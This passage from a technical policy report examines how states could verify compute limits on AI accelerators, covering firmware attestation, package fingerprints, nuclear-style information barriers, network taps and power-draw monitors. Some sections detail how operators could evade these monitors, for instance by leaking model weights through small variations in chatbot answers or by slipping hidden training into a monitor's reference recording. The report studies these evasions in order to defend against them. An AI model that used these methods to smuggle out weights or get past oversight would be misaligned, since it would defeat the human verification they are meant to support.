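M₁ = H(M₀ ‖ code₁), M₂ = H(M₁ ‖ code₂),

and so on, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The final value depends on every stage and on their order.

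The chain can't verify its own first step, because malicious start-up code can report the hash of the legitimate version. Baker and colleagues compare this to compilers that hide their own trojans, and expect firmware attestation to detect at least the less sophisticated attacks. Inspectors may have to image the memory that holds the earliest code to find more sophisticated ones.

Checking start-up code is manageable when it is stored in read-only memory in the silicon. The pattern of the masks normally fixes the memory's contents, so every die made from the same masks should hold the same code. Suppose the code occupies 64 kilobytes (524,288 bits) and recognition software misreads 0.1% of the bits. Comparing the images with the disclosed code would then produce about 520 mismatches, which an analyst could recheck in roughly nine hours at a minute each. Some designs store the bits through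 doping, and reading them would require the dopant-sensitive imaging described earlier.

The code's permanence also makes its flaws hard to fix. Baker and colleagues note that researchers found a flaw in Apple's start-up memory that the company could not patch electronically. An agreement should therefore keep this code short enough to prove correct before production. Designers sometimes add a small writable area that can override parts of the read-only code, so that they can fix mistakes without new masks. Reviewers would have to find any such area and make sure that the agreed process controls it.

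Later stages of firmware usually sit in rewritable memory, often in a separate chip on the same card. Inspectors could remove that memory chip and read it with their own equipment instead of relying on the accelerator to report its contents. The accelerator could still have a second copy of the firmware in undeclared storage, so this check would complement the hash without replacing it.

### Agreeing on what honest firmware looks like

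A measurement is useful only if inspectors know what value to expect. Normally the maker publishes the expected value, called a reference measurement. If the firmware is open source, both states can compile it and compare the results. This requires a build process that gives identical output each time, which Huawei struggled to provide for Britain's reviewers.

Baker and colleagues propose another option for code that the inspected side wants to keep private. The two sides would emulate a compliant start-up on a computer that protects private data, and use the resulting measurements as the reference. The inspecting side would learn the measurements without seeing the code. For this to work, the emulator would have to reproduce the real chip's start-up exactly, including any settings that enter the hash. Both sides would also have to trust the computer, which probably rules out one built around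 Huawei's own Kunpeng processors. A matching hash would show only that the chip runs the firmware from the emulation, so someone would still have to establish that this firmware keeps an accurate log.

An operator might also run honest firmware while inspectors are asking and switch to something else afterwards. Baker and colleagues list several defences:

- A firmware update could remove the option to turn secure boot off. Chip companies have attempted this before, but left vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit.
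- A hardware counter could go up on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware.
- Inspectors could send queries at random times and demand quick answers, though this may be impossible if the data centre is cut off from outside networks.
- Sensors outside the chip, such as electricity meters, could help show that it has been running continuously.

The counter gives the most direct evidence, provided it is too large to run past its maximum and return to zero. A 64-bit counter would be large enough. Inspectors would have to include the counter when they review and image the block.

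### Who approves the updates

O'Gara and colleagues note that some governance features might need only a firmware or driver update on hardware that already has functions such as secure boot. A later update could also remove the feature, so whoever approves updates effectively controls it.

Baker and colleagues suggest that revoking keys could transfer the authority to approve system software from the maker to a chosen inspector. On a chip that stores its approval keys in fuses, this could mean burning a fuse that permanently disables the maker's key. Inspectors would then try to install firmware signed with the disabled key to check that the chip rejects it, and reviewers would check that the circuit has no other place to store a key.

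If the inspecting state alone controlled firmware updates, it could install firmware that spied on its rival or shut down the rival's chips. A chip that accepted only updates signed by both states would prevent either from changing the firmware alone. The chip would also need a version counter that can only increase, so that an operator could not reinstall an old release that both states had signed before they knew about its flaws.

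Requiring two signatures would delay repairs. Caliptra's maintainers fixed the 34 firmware flaws described earlier at about one a week. If each repair needed approval from Washington and Beijing, known flaws could stay open for months. The two sides could agree on a deadline for reviewing urgent repairs. They could also keep the governance firmware separate from the software that makes the chip fast, so that Huawei could update that software freely.

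### Recognising a chip in the data centre

The inspectors' register should link each public key to a serial number, a wafer lot and physical measurements of the package. The serial number leads inspectors to the right entry but proves little, because anyone can copy an identifier that never changes, as Yu and Devadas explain in *Pervasive, Dynamic Authentication of Physical Items*. The lot number connects the chip to the masks that printed it and to the sample dies that a laboratory took apart.

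Physical fingerprints could link the entry to a particular package. Dhanuskodi and colleagues photographed moulded plastic packages with inexpensive cameras and extracted recognisable points from the surface. Even packages from the same mould differ, because the moulding compound contains mineral particles of 20 to 100 micrometres that settle in random positions. The maker signs the list of points and stores it in a database, and a buyer photographs the chip again and compares. In a test with more than 100 chips, authentication took less than 150 milliseconds. The team also tumbled chips with abrasive grit to test how well the fingerprints survived wear.

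A hundred chips are too few to establish a very low rate of false matches. They form 4,950 pairs, and even if no pair matched by mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06%.

Liu and colleagues measured error rates for several kinds of surface feature. They report the equal error rate, the rate at the setting where the system wrongly rejects genuine chips as often as it wrongly accepts others. The last column applies each rate to the 160,000 chips planned for Inner Mongolia.

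| Feature compared | Equal error rate | Genuine chips wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bright reflections in a video | 0.08% | 128 |
| Surface slopes estimated from photographs | 2% | 3,200 |
| Brightness in photographs | 5% | 8,000 |

The photographs have to line up precisely. For the surface Liu and colleagues examined, a shift of about 21 micrometres cut the correlation with the original to below 0.5.

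An error rate of 0.08% is low enough to check a chip against its own entry, but too high if a maker can search for matches. A non-compliant chip would match about 860 of the 1.07 million registered chips. Huawei could give it the serial number of one of these and put the real chip in storage. If inspectors required three independent fingerprints, each with the same error rate, the expected number of matches would fall below 0.001, while false rejections would rise to about 384 among the 160,000 chips. A successful swap would also need the registered chip's private key, so neither a matching fingerprint nor a copied key would be enough alone.

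These methods may not transfer directly to AI accelerators. Both teams studied plastic packages, while a large accelerator typically has a metal lid or bare silicon under its cooler. Their threat models don't fit well either. Dhanuskodi and colleagues assume that the company enrolling the chips packages only legitimate ones, and that nobody would profit from moving a die into another package. A state might move one anyway. Some of Liu's collaborators have since published a paper on the weaknesses of surface fingerprints, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Counterfeit Prevention Systems Utilizing Physically Unclonable Surface Features* (Nakra, Rashid and colleagues, 2025).

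Fingerprints from inside the package would be harder to transfer. *BumpPrint* describes using sound waves to image the solder bumps inside a package, sorting the bumps into types and counting the positions where two patterns differ. The bumps hold the die in place, so removing the die would disturb them. Acoustic microscopes normally need water between the instrument and the sample, so the method suits a packaging plant better than a working server.

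Electrical measurements could reveal that someone has replaced a chip on a circuit board. *PDNPulse* (2022) describes tests on the wiring that delivers power to a board's chips. The wiring's electrical response changes with the parts attached to it. The tests distinguished counterfeit processors from genuine ones on two kinds of development board. On one kind, a single threshold gave both false alarms and missed counterfeits, but combining all the measurements separated the counterfeits clearly from the genuine processors.

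Seals would reduce how often inspectors need to take fingerprints. An inspector could seal each server after checking the chips inside, and later check only the seal. With eight chips per server, the Inner Mongolia site would need 20,000 seals, not far below the 25,000 that the IAEA verifies worldwide in a year. Each server repair would require breaking a seal, though. If 5% of the servers needed repair in a year, inspectors would have to witness about three repairs a day or recheck the servers afterward.

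### Recalling chips from service

Inspectors would still need to take some installed chips apart, because a seal or fingerprint can't reveal a mistake made before enrolment. Baker describes inspections in which inspectors choose a random sample by unique identifier, the data centre's operator provides access, and the inspectors check the chips for tampering. For a chip with a governance feature, a recall could proceed as follows:

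1. The inspectors choose serial numbers at random and without notice.
2. They watch the operator shut down and remove each chip, so that nobody can exchange it on the way.
3. They compare its fingerprints with the register and send it a random number while it is isolated from every other device.
4. A laboratory delayers it and compares the security block and start-up code with the agreed design.

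Inspectors need to check the fingerprint before delayering a chip because delayering destroys the key and the package. If the fingerprint matches but the circuit doesn't, the problem probably arose before enrolment, perhaps through an undeclared mask. If the circuit matches but the fingerprint doesn't, the chip may have come from another server or the measurement may have failed. At a false rejection rate of 0.08%, inspectors who test 300 recalled chips have about a 21% chance of getting at least one false rejection, so they would need to repeat the measurement before accusing anyone.

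Recalling 300 of the site's 160,000 chips, less than 0.2%, would give about a 95% chance of finding a bad chip if 1% were bad. The inspected state might reasonably ask for replacements, and for a way to erase any data left in the package before it leaves the building. Inspectors could keep one untouched die from each production lot in joint storage. If a recalled chip was bad, the laboratory could open the stored die from its lot to check whether the factory had made the whole lot that way.

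## Inspecting without exposing chip secrets

A laboratory that delayers recalled chips gets detailed images of a rival's best processor, and it needs the rival's layout file to compare them with. Huawei and SMIC would resist revealing either, as would Nvidia and TSMC under a reciprocal agreement.

### What the inspected side could lose

Most obviously, the inspected state could lose commercial secrets. A layout shows how engineers arranged the computing cores and moved data between them, and the shapes of its cells show how tightly the factory can pack transistors. A competitor that also had the RTL could copy the design or adapt it for another factory. The inspected state can't take this information back if the agreement collapses.

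Reviewers also look for weaknesses, some of which an attacker could use. If American reviewers found a flaw in the start-up code of every Ascend 970, they could report it, or pass it to an intelligence agency that wanted to break into Chinese data centres. China couldn't tell which flaws they had left unreported.

Inspections could also identify targets for sanctions or sabotage. Opening a package shows whose parts are inside. TechInsights found South Korean memory in the Ascend 910C, and Epoch AI thinks smuggled memory goes into some 950DTs. US officials could use such evidence to try to trace a supplier and cut it off. Inspectors at SMIC would see which imported machines the factory can't replace.

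Governments have accepted some comparable risks. Baker notes that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But the AI secrecy concerns he discusses are mainly about chip users' data and software. A chip's layout is more like the design of a warhead, which nuclear states guard much more closely than the location of a base.

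### China's questions about the H20

China has already been unable to check a rival's chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip intended for the Chinese market, and to submit relevant materials (Fortune, 2025). The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American AI experts, who it said had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature (TRT World, 2025).

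An Nvidia spokesperson denied the allegation that evening, telling a Chinese newspaper that the company's chips have no back doors and give nobody remote access or control. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) reports the denial and adds that a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips should not have such controls, in response to proposals for hardware that could disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge or consent.

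The dispute shows how easily one state can see another's governance feature as a back door. The mechanisms that researchers propose include proof of location and licences that a chip needs to run, and the Chinese regulator described tracking and remote shutdown as security risks. Nvidia's denial gave China no more evidence than a similar statement from Huawei would give the United States. To prove its denial, Nvidia would have had to open its design to Chinese reviewers.

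In December 2025 Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that sales remain small because Beijing has been slow to approve purchases. Beijing may prefer domestic chips, but the sales terms would not reassure a regulator worried about tampering, because the chips travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which collects a 25% tariff on them.

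### Information barriers in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. A detector can confirm that a warhead is genuine by measuring the energies of the gamma rays it gives off, but this measurement would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, devices that measure something secret and show only whether it passes or fails.

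The device can test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or it can compare the measurement with a template recorded from a warhead the inspectors trust, for example one they picked at random from a missile. The template is secret too, so someone has to store it safely.

For both sides to trust the device, the inspected side, which nuclear specialists call the host, must check that it leaks no secrets, and inspectors must check that its results are genuine. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host who owns the nuclear weapon, builds the machine and controls its surroundings can always make it show green. In a report on joint research with Britain, the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) concluded that effective monitoring depends on balancing the need to protect information with the need to give inspectors enough of it.

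At Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, addressed the problem that each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. They proposed this procedure:

1. Both sides design the device together, and neither adds a part that the other doesn't fully understand.
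2. The host examines several identical copies and satisfies itself that none leaks.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random to use, and one or more to take home.
4. The inspectors' laboratory takes the second group apart and compares them with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for use, and then make the measurement with it.

The random choice limits the host's chance of cheating successfully. Suppose the host prepares ten copies and rigs some of them. It succeeds if the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home only honest ones. If they take home one copy, the host does best by rigging five, which gives it a 28% chance of success. If they take home three, it does best by rigging two, which gives it a 13% chance of success and the inspectors a 53% chance of taking home a rigged copy. But if the host rigs only one copy, the inspectors have a 10% chance of picking it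 for use, however many of the others they open. Reducing that chance below 1% would require more than 100 copies.

MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that the practicalities are not well understood. They also assume that both governments are committed to the agreement, which is optimistic for inspections meant to catch cheating.

Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, adds a Sandia method of buying components and even compilers anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter. He also warns that inspectors can't take a device apart once it has measured something secret. Performance tests won't reveal a "hidden switch", the nuclear equivalent of a hidden override.

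### Trusting old electronics

The measuring device also contains chips, so inspectors have to verify those too. Kütt and Glaser (2019) found in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that designers had repeatedly praised simplicity but used complex parts. One American information barrier took its measurements on a computer running Windows XP, and Kütt and Glaser's own earlier prototype ran Linux on a proprietary processor. They concluded that after about thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would allow near a real warhead and that an inspector would trust.

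They built their next prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists and researchers have mapped its whole circuit from photographs and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. The chip is also unlikely to contain a back door for cheating in warhead inspections, because it was designed before the inspection equipment was. It runs at one million cycles a second, which leaves little spare capacity for hidden software.

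The prototype counts 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes and sorts them into 12 energy bands. It then compares the counts with the template by calculating

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the measured count in band i, Tᵢ is the template's count, and Σ adds up the 12 results. A small value means that the two match. Kütt and Glaser tested the prototype with radioactive cobalt as the genuine item and the same cobalt plus a little caesium as the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the two sets of scores were clearly separate. With no errors in 150 trials, the true error rate could still be up to about 2%, and a laboratory source is a much easier case than a warhead whose owner wants to deceive the detector.

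A cheating host could also replace the old processor with a modern copy that looks identical. Kütt and Glaser therefore plan to compare the chip with its known circuit, perhaps using X-ray microscopy. Verifying an Ascend chip poses the same problem, but with billions of transistors instead of thousands.

### What Britain and Norway learned

Britain and Norway tested information barriers in a June 2009 exercise. Norway played Torland, a nuclear state that had invited inspectors from Luvania, played by Britain, to watch it dismantle a bomb. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The two countries had designed the barrier together, and each had built one. Each device showed a green or red light and then deleted its data.

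Luvania's inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the object had stayed in their sight or under seal throughout, but they couldn't confirm that it was the bomb Torland had declared. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) calls this the initialization problem. The teams also only simulated the check on whether the measuring equipment could be trusted. Seals peeled off painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have made measurements unsupervised.

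The countries swapped roles in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to a UK government presentation (2012). Organisers told the host to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer information. The host refused to provide building plans or discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and couldn't tell whether the host could fool the detector.

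By 2012 the barrier had improved enough to measure real plutonium, and Norway and the United Kingdom tested it on samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still described it as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

### Adapting the methods to chips

Nobody has published a tested information barrier for chip images. The options below combine the nuclear methods with the imaging and design checks covered earlier.

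| Option | What the inspecting side sees | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare images with a sealed layout | Pass or fail, and perhaps pictures of mismatches | A back door that is already in the sealed layout |
| Disclose only the security block and control circuitry | That part of the design in full | A bypass elsewhere on the die |
| Mask images of the rest | The general plan of the die, and a few small areas | Small circuits in the masked areas |
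| Use a third-party laboratory | A report | Anything the laboratory misses or conceals |

#### A sealed layout

The inspected state could publish a hash of its layout file, which would commit it to that file without revealing the contents. It would then load the file into a comparing machine in a shielded room. The machine would check the hash, compare the microscope's images with the layout, and show the result. It would have to run for the same time whatever it found, so that its running time didn't reveal anything about the chip. Tolk describes the same problem in nuclear inspection, where a short measurement reveals a strong radioactive source.

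If the machine showed inspectors only a red or green light, the result would be too crude. At the false alarm rate that Puschner and colleagues measured on their 28-nanometre chip, a die with five billion cells would produce about 1.2 million mismatches, which would hide a 300-cell override. The machine could image two dies from the same wafer and report only the places where both differed from the layout. If false alarms occurred at random, about 300 would remain, and inspectors could look at a small picture of each. But dust and debris, which would vary between dies, explained less than a third of the false alarms in that test. If all the others recurred on every die, more than 800,000 would remain.

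Even a perfect match between the silicon and the sealed file leaves the initialization problem, because inspectors wouldn't know whether the design in the file does what the inspected state claims. The machine could do part of the design review itself. The inspected state would supply a proof that the cores can't start without the security block, and the machine would check it against the sealed netlist, which is much simpler than finding a proof. The machine would also have to confirm that the netlist and the layout agree. But no human reviewer could read the design and notice a problem that the proof didn't cover.

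#### Who vouches for the comparing machine

A vintage computer such as the Apple IIe would need 25 years to compare one layer of an Ascend 950 die if it spent about 50 microseconds on each pixel, the time it takes to record one gamma ray. A thousand of them working in parallel would need nine days. Software would be a larger obstacle than speed, since aligning images and recognising cells almost certainly takes far more than the 4,000 bytes of Kütt and Glaser's program. The two sides could buy newer second-hand computers anonymously, but these have much more room for hidden functions.

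*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a nuclear information barrier in which the host provides the hardware that handles secret data and the inspectors provide its firmware. Each side also brings its own unit for communicating the result.

For chips, the inspecting side might do better to supply the entire computer and agree never to take it back. Inspectors could then trust the result, and the inspected side would only need to prevent leaks. It could do so by running the computer in a shielded room that blocks radio signals and destroying the computer afterwards. If the only output were a red or green light, even malicious software could leak only one bit per run. Pictures of mismatches are riskier because malicious software could hide other parts of the layout in them. The inspected side would want to see each picture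 before releasing it, and inspectors would have to treat a refusal as a failed comparison.

Inspectors would still need to check the microscope, because if the inspected side controlled it, that side could send the computer false images drawn from the layout. Inspectors could test the microscope on their own chips, but a hidden switch might make it produce accurate images until it detected an Ascend die. They could reduce this risk, at considerable expense, by choosing at random from several microscopes made in a third country and taking others apart.

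#### Disclosing part of the chip

The security block is the easiest part to disclose, particularly if both states adopt the same open design. Sharing a design would also discourage reviewers from keeping flaws secret, because those flaws would remain in their own country's chips.

To let inspectors check for a bypass, the inspected side would also have to reveal the circuitry that controls the cores and the wires leading to that circuitry. If the revealed area came to 30 square millimetres, as assumed earlier, it would be 7.5% of the Ascend 950 die. Inspectors would have to trust the inspected side's claim that nothing in the other 92.5% can start a computation, or examine some of that area too.

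For the rest of the die, the inspected side could release masked images that show the outlines of the memory blocks and cores but not the cells inside them. The host in the Norwegian exercise used shrouds similarly, and inspectors worried that these might hide shielded containers or radioactive sources. Chip inspectors could ask to see small, randomly chosen areas unmasked. The inspected side would first divide the layout into tiles and publish a separate hash of each, mixing in a secret random number so that nobody could work out the contents by guessing. It would then reveal only the tiles that the inspectors chose.

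If the inspectors uncovered 10,000 tiles, each 10 micrometres square, they would see 0.25% of a 400-square-millimetre die and have about a 93% chance of hitting a hidden control processor of 0.1 square millimetres. The disclosed tile would match the silicon, so they would still have to recognise it as control logic. The chance of hitting an override trigger of 10 square micrometres would be less than 0.5%.

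Norway and the United Kingdom noted that individually harmless answers can become sensitive when inspectors combine them. If inspectors chose 10,000 new tiles on each of 100 chips of the same design, they would uncover about 22% of the layer. The agreement would therefore need to limit how much inspectors can uncover of each design in total, as well as in each inspection.

#### A third-party laboratory

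A neutral laboratory could take the chips apart, compare them with the full layout and send both governments a short report, so the rival state would never receive the design. MacArthur and colleagues allow for a third party such as the IAEA to take over some of the inspectors' work. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways for the agency to verify secret forms of weapons material.

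The inspecting state would have to trust the laboratory's competence and independence, and the inspected state would have to trust its security. A single hacked server or bribed employee could expose the chip's whole layout. Few countries have laboratories that can image a 7-nanometre-class chip, and most of those countries have close ties to one side. One compromise would be a jointly staffed laboratory on the inspected state's territory, where the inspecting state's experts could see the images but not take them home. The British centre that Huawei owned and government-cleared staff ran was a little like this.

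### How much disclosure would really cost

The secrecy objection may be weaker than it sounds. Reported thefts of leading chip designs weaken it for the companies affected. Anyone who obtains an Ascend chip can also have it delayered and imaged by a firm such as TechInsights, so inspections would mainly add the design files and certainty about what the images show. SMIC also uses an older type of process than TSMC, which prints smaller features with extreme-ultraviolet machines, so a Taiwanese or American competitor would have little reason to copy SMIC's.

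China could reply that its rivals would use the information to block SMIC rather than copy it. SMIC's ability to print fine wires without extreme-ultraviolet machines is valuable because export controls were meant to prevent it. Officials who understood how SMIC does this could restrict the tools and chemicals it depends on.

An agreement would also be most intrusive for the chips with the newest secrets, because a log could only be built into a future chip such as the Ascend 970. Huawei would presumably want to protect any new methods it used in that chip, and later its stacked logic.

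Some of this conflict is avoidable. A finished chip shows what the factory printed, but not the machine settings and chemical steps it used, so China would reveal less by handing over finished dies than by admitting inspectors to SMIC's production floor. China could also remove the memory stacks from each package before handing over the compute dies, so that the laboratory didn't learn who made the memory. Inspectors would then need another way to check the memory, such as an X-ray machine behind an information barrier that reported only the number of dies in each stack.

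The two sides could also delay disclosure. China might publish the hash of the Ascend 970's layout in 2028 and promise to disclose the file in 2033, when the design would be several generations old. Until then, inspectors would rely on the sealed comparison and the disclosed control circuitry. If the file contained a back door, inspectors would find it years too late to stop the training runs it had hidden, but Chinese officials deciding in 2028 whether to add one would know that they would almost certainly have to hand over the evidence themselves.

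## Putting the feature in a separate device

The two states could also leave Huawei's chip as it is and put the governance feature in a small separate device that both have vetted. The inspecting state would not have to trust a rival's designer and factory for the part that keeps the log. Such a device could monitor the roughly 2.3 million Ascend chips from 2025 and 2026, whose circuits nobody can change now.

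### Guards, taps and sensors

One proposal, flexHEG, seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guard processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the chip's memory is also inside the enclosure, so everything entering or leaving has to pass the guard. The guard can sign and encrypt a log and, optionally, enforce rules on what the chip may do. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adds that the chip should disable itself if someone tampers with it, and that several parties should have to approve any change to the rules. After the H20 dispute over remote shutdown, Beijing might accept a guard that only keeps records more readily than one that can block the chip's work.

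A network tap copies the traffic on a link without disrupting it. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that technicians can fit them between a data centre and the outside world or at several levels inside it. O'Gara and colleagues count network cards and switches among the hardware that could carry a governance feature, so a tap need not be an extra device.

An analog sensor measures a physical quantity, such as power draw or temperature, and reads no data. Inspectors check whether the measurements fit the work the operator has declared.

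### Following one answer through a tap

The most detailed public design for a tap comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It covers the links between a data centre and the outside world. Suppose that a customer sends a question to a chatbot running on Ascend chips:

1. The question arrives encrypted. A gateway decrypts it and passes it to the tap as readable text.
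2. The tap overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that a sender can normally choose freely, because an operator could hide messages there. The new values come from random numbers that both states generate jointly.
3. The tap holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
4. The tap calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspecting side, which notes the time. The operator keeps the text.
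5. The chatbot's answer leaves through the same tap, which hashes it too.
6. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator brings the matching text to a secure facility, with the model and settings it declared for that job. The facility checks the text against the hash, runs the model again and compares the answers.

If an undeclared model wrote the answer, the second run should produce something different. If the operator used the link to send out the weights of a secretly trained model, the operator would have no innocent text to match the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 random records gives a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. They leave the design of the secure facility to other researchers.

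Neither state has to trust the other's processors in this scheme. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The inspected side can confirm that only hashes leave the building, and the inspecting side can confirm that nobody has altered them.

### Why a separate device is easier to vet

A tap doesn't need to do AI arithmetic, so its circuit can be small and made with an old manufacturing process. A simple circuit for SHA-256, a common hash function, processes 512 bits in 64 clock cycles. If it runs at 400 million cycles a second, it handles 3.2 gigabits a second, so 32 copies could keep up with a link of 100 gigabits a second, a typical speed at the edge of a data centre.

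Imaging such a chip would also be quick. The narrowest wires on a 65-nanometre process are roughly 100 nanometres wide, so inspectors could use 30-nanometre pixels. At the beam speed assumed earlier, imaging 20 layers of a 25-square-millimetre chip would take about 15 hours. At the speed Puschner and colleagues reached in their 2023 experiment, which was 34 times slower, it would take about three weeks. They detected every planted change at 65 nanometres, but designers would still have to avoid cells that look alike.

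Many countries have factories that can make such chips. The two states could order the same design from several of them, supervise production together, and open randomly chosen copies, as in the nuclear procedures. Baker and colleagues recommend a simple, open design that is the same for all parties. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the guard and its enclosure separate so that different parties can design and make them.

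A flexHEG guard would be harder to vet than a tap because it needs a reliable clock, a secure random number generator and protection against attacks that get through the enclosure, and it may have to encrypt the chip's whole data stream. The enclosure is also a weak point. According to the abstract of a talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), tamper-evident enclosures and secure boot have limits against attackers with unlimited time.

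### Data rates and Huawei's own links

Taps closer to the chip capture more of the computation but have to handle much more data. Baker and colleagues estimate that traffic is on the order of terabytes a second near the chip and 100 gigabytes a second between servers. The table shows how these rates affect the device, using the same hash circuit.

| Position of the tap | Traffic per tap | Hash circuits needed | What it misses |
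|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | 12.5 gigabytes a second | 32 | All work inside the building |
| Between servers | About 100 gigabytes a second | 250 | Work inside each server |
| Between chips | 1 terabyte a second or more | 2,500 or more | Work inside each chip |

If a server exchanged 100 gigabytes a second with other servers, a tap on that traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. If DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia had 20,000 such servers, a sample of one part in a million would come to about 170 terabytes a day.

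Baker and colleagues say that tapping a link near the chip, such as Nvidia's NVLink, would be difficult because engineers would have to replace or modify proprietary technology. Ascend's equivalent is Huawei's UnifiedBus. A tap maker would need Huawei's specifications, and probably changes to the cabinets. The memory shares a package with the compute dies, so tapping that connection would require a new package. Even taps between servers would be slow to install. If each took an hour to fit, 50 technicians working 40 hours a week would need ten weeks for the 20,000 servers.

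Inspectors would also need to determine whether the sampled data belongs to the declared workload, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. They suggest taking some of the small programs that the chips ran and rerunning them on secure hardware, which would show whether the chips' instructions work as documented. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the operator would have to disclose the keys inside a facility that the operator supervises.

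### Traffic that avoids the tap

An operator could run an extra cable around the tap or carry a disk out of the building, so inspectors would still need cameras and physical searches. Cankaya and colleagues also list radio signals, signals sent through the power lines and changes in heat as ways around the tap. An edge tap only makes the results of hidden work hard to get out of the building. It can't prevent the work itself, and it is little help if the result is short, such as a yes or no.

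The largest leak they estimate is in the chatbot's answers. Two honest runs of a model can differ slightly because of how chips round numbers, so the check has to allow small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. At about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word), 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer, but even 1% of that rate would move the model in less than eight months.

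Operators could close most of this gap by making models give exactly the same answer each time. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published software for this, supposedly with little loss of speed. An operator could also hide bits by choosing where an answer breaks off and blaming a hardware fault, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak only about one kilobit a day.

Taps also can't monitor sites that the inspecting side doesn't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft describing a tap-based system, leaves undeclared data centres out of its scope and treats them as mainly a political problem.

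### Checking the power supply

Sensors are easier to install, and researchers have tested them on real hardware. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the declared work, so it needed no examples of cheating. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among declared inference, typically after three seconds.

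It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 160,000 chips would produce about 18,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips or respond only to repeated alarms. The test covered a small model on one chip, and none of the disguises changed in response to the detector. According to Kimpson, earlier classifiers that learned from examples of training failed more often against one disguise they hadn't been trained on, and detection fell to 43% in one study.

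The reference recordings are the most vulnerable part. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 windows of declared work, about 28 minutes. When he added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to this recording, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training run and raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recording being made and make sure the operator can't train during it. They could also test the monitor with hidden training of their own, provided it is as well hidden as a cheating operator's would be.

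A large advantage of this method for an Ascend chip is that inspectors don't need Huawei's figures for how much power the chip should use, because they compare the chip with its own earlier behaviour.

### When the data sheet is false

Other checks do depend on the maker's figures. Baker and colleagues describe an accounting method in which inspectors count the hours that the chips were active and subtract the hours that the declared work should have taken:

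accounted chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. If the data sheet understates the peak, the declared work appears to explain more hours than it really took. Suppose that Huawei rates a chip at 1,000 trillion operations a second and it can really do 1,250 trillion. Work that should fill an hour would take 48 minutes, leaving a fifth of the time for something else. Across 160,000 chips that equals 32,000 chips, well above the 10,000 that Baker's 2023 report treats as the minimum for a serious violation.

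Baker and colleagues suggest checking the claim by comparing the chip with known reference chips, or by delayering it and examining its features. A chip's peak speed is its number of arithmetic units multiplied by the operations each performs per tick and the ticks per second. Inspectors can count the units in images, including any spare cores that the maker says it has disabled. The clock speed is harder to establish, because a maker can sell a chip at a lower speed than it can reach. Timing a known job would not expose a chip that runs slowly until it receives a secret command. Power meters could help, because a chip's power use rises faster than its speed, so a chip running above its declared clock speed should draw noticeably more power.

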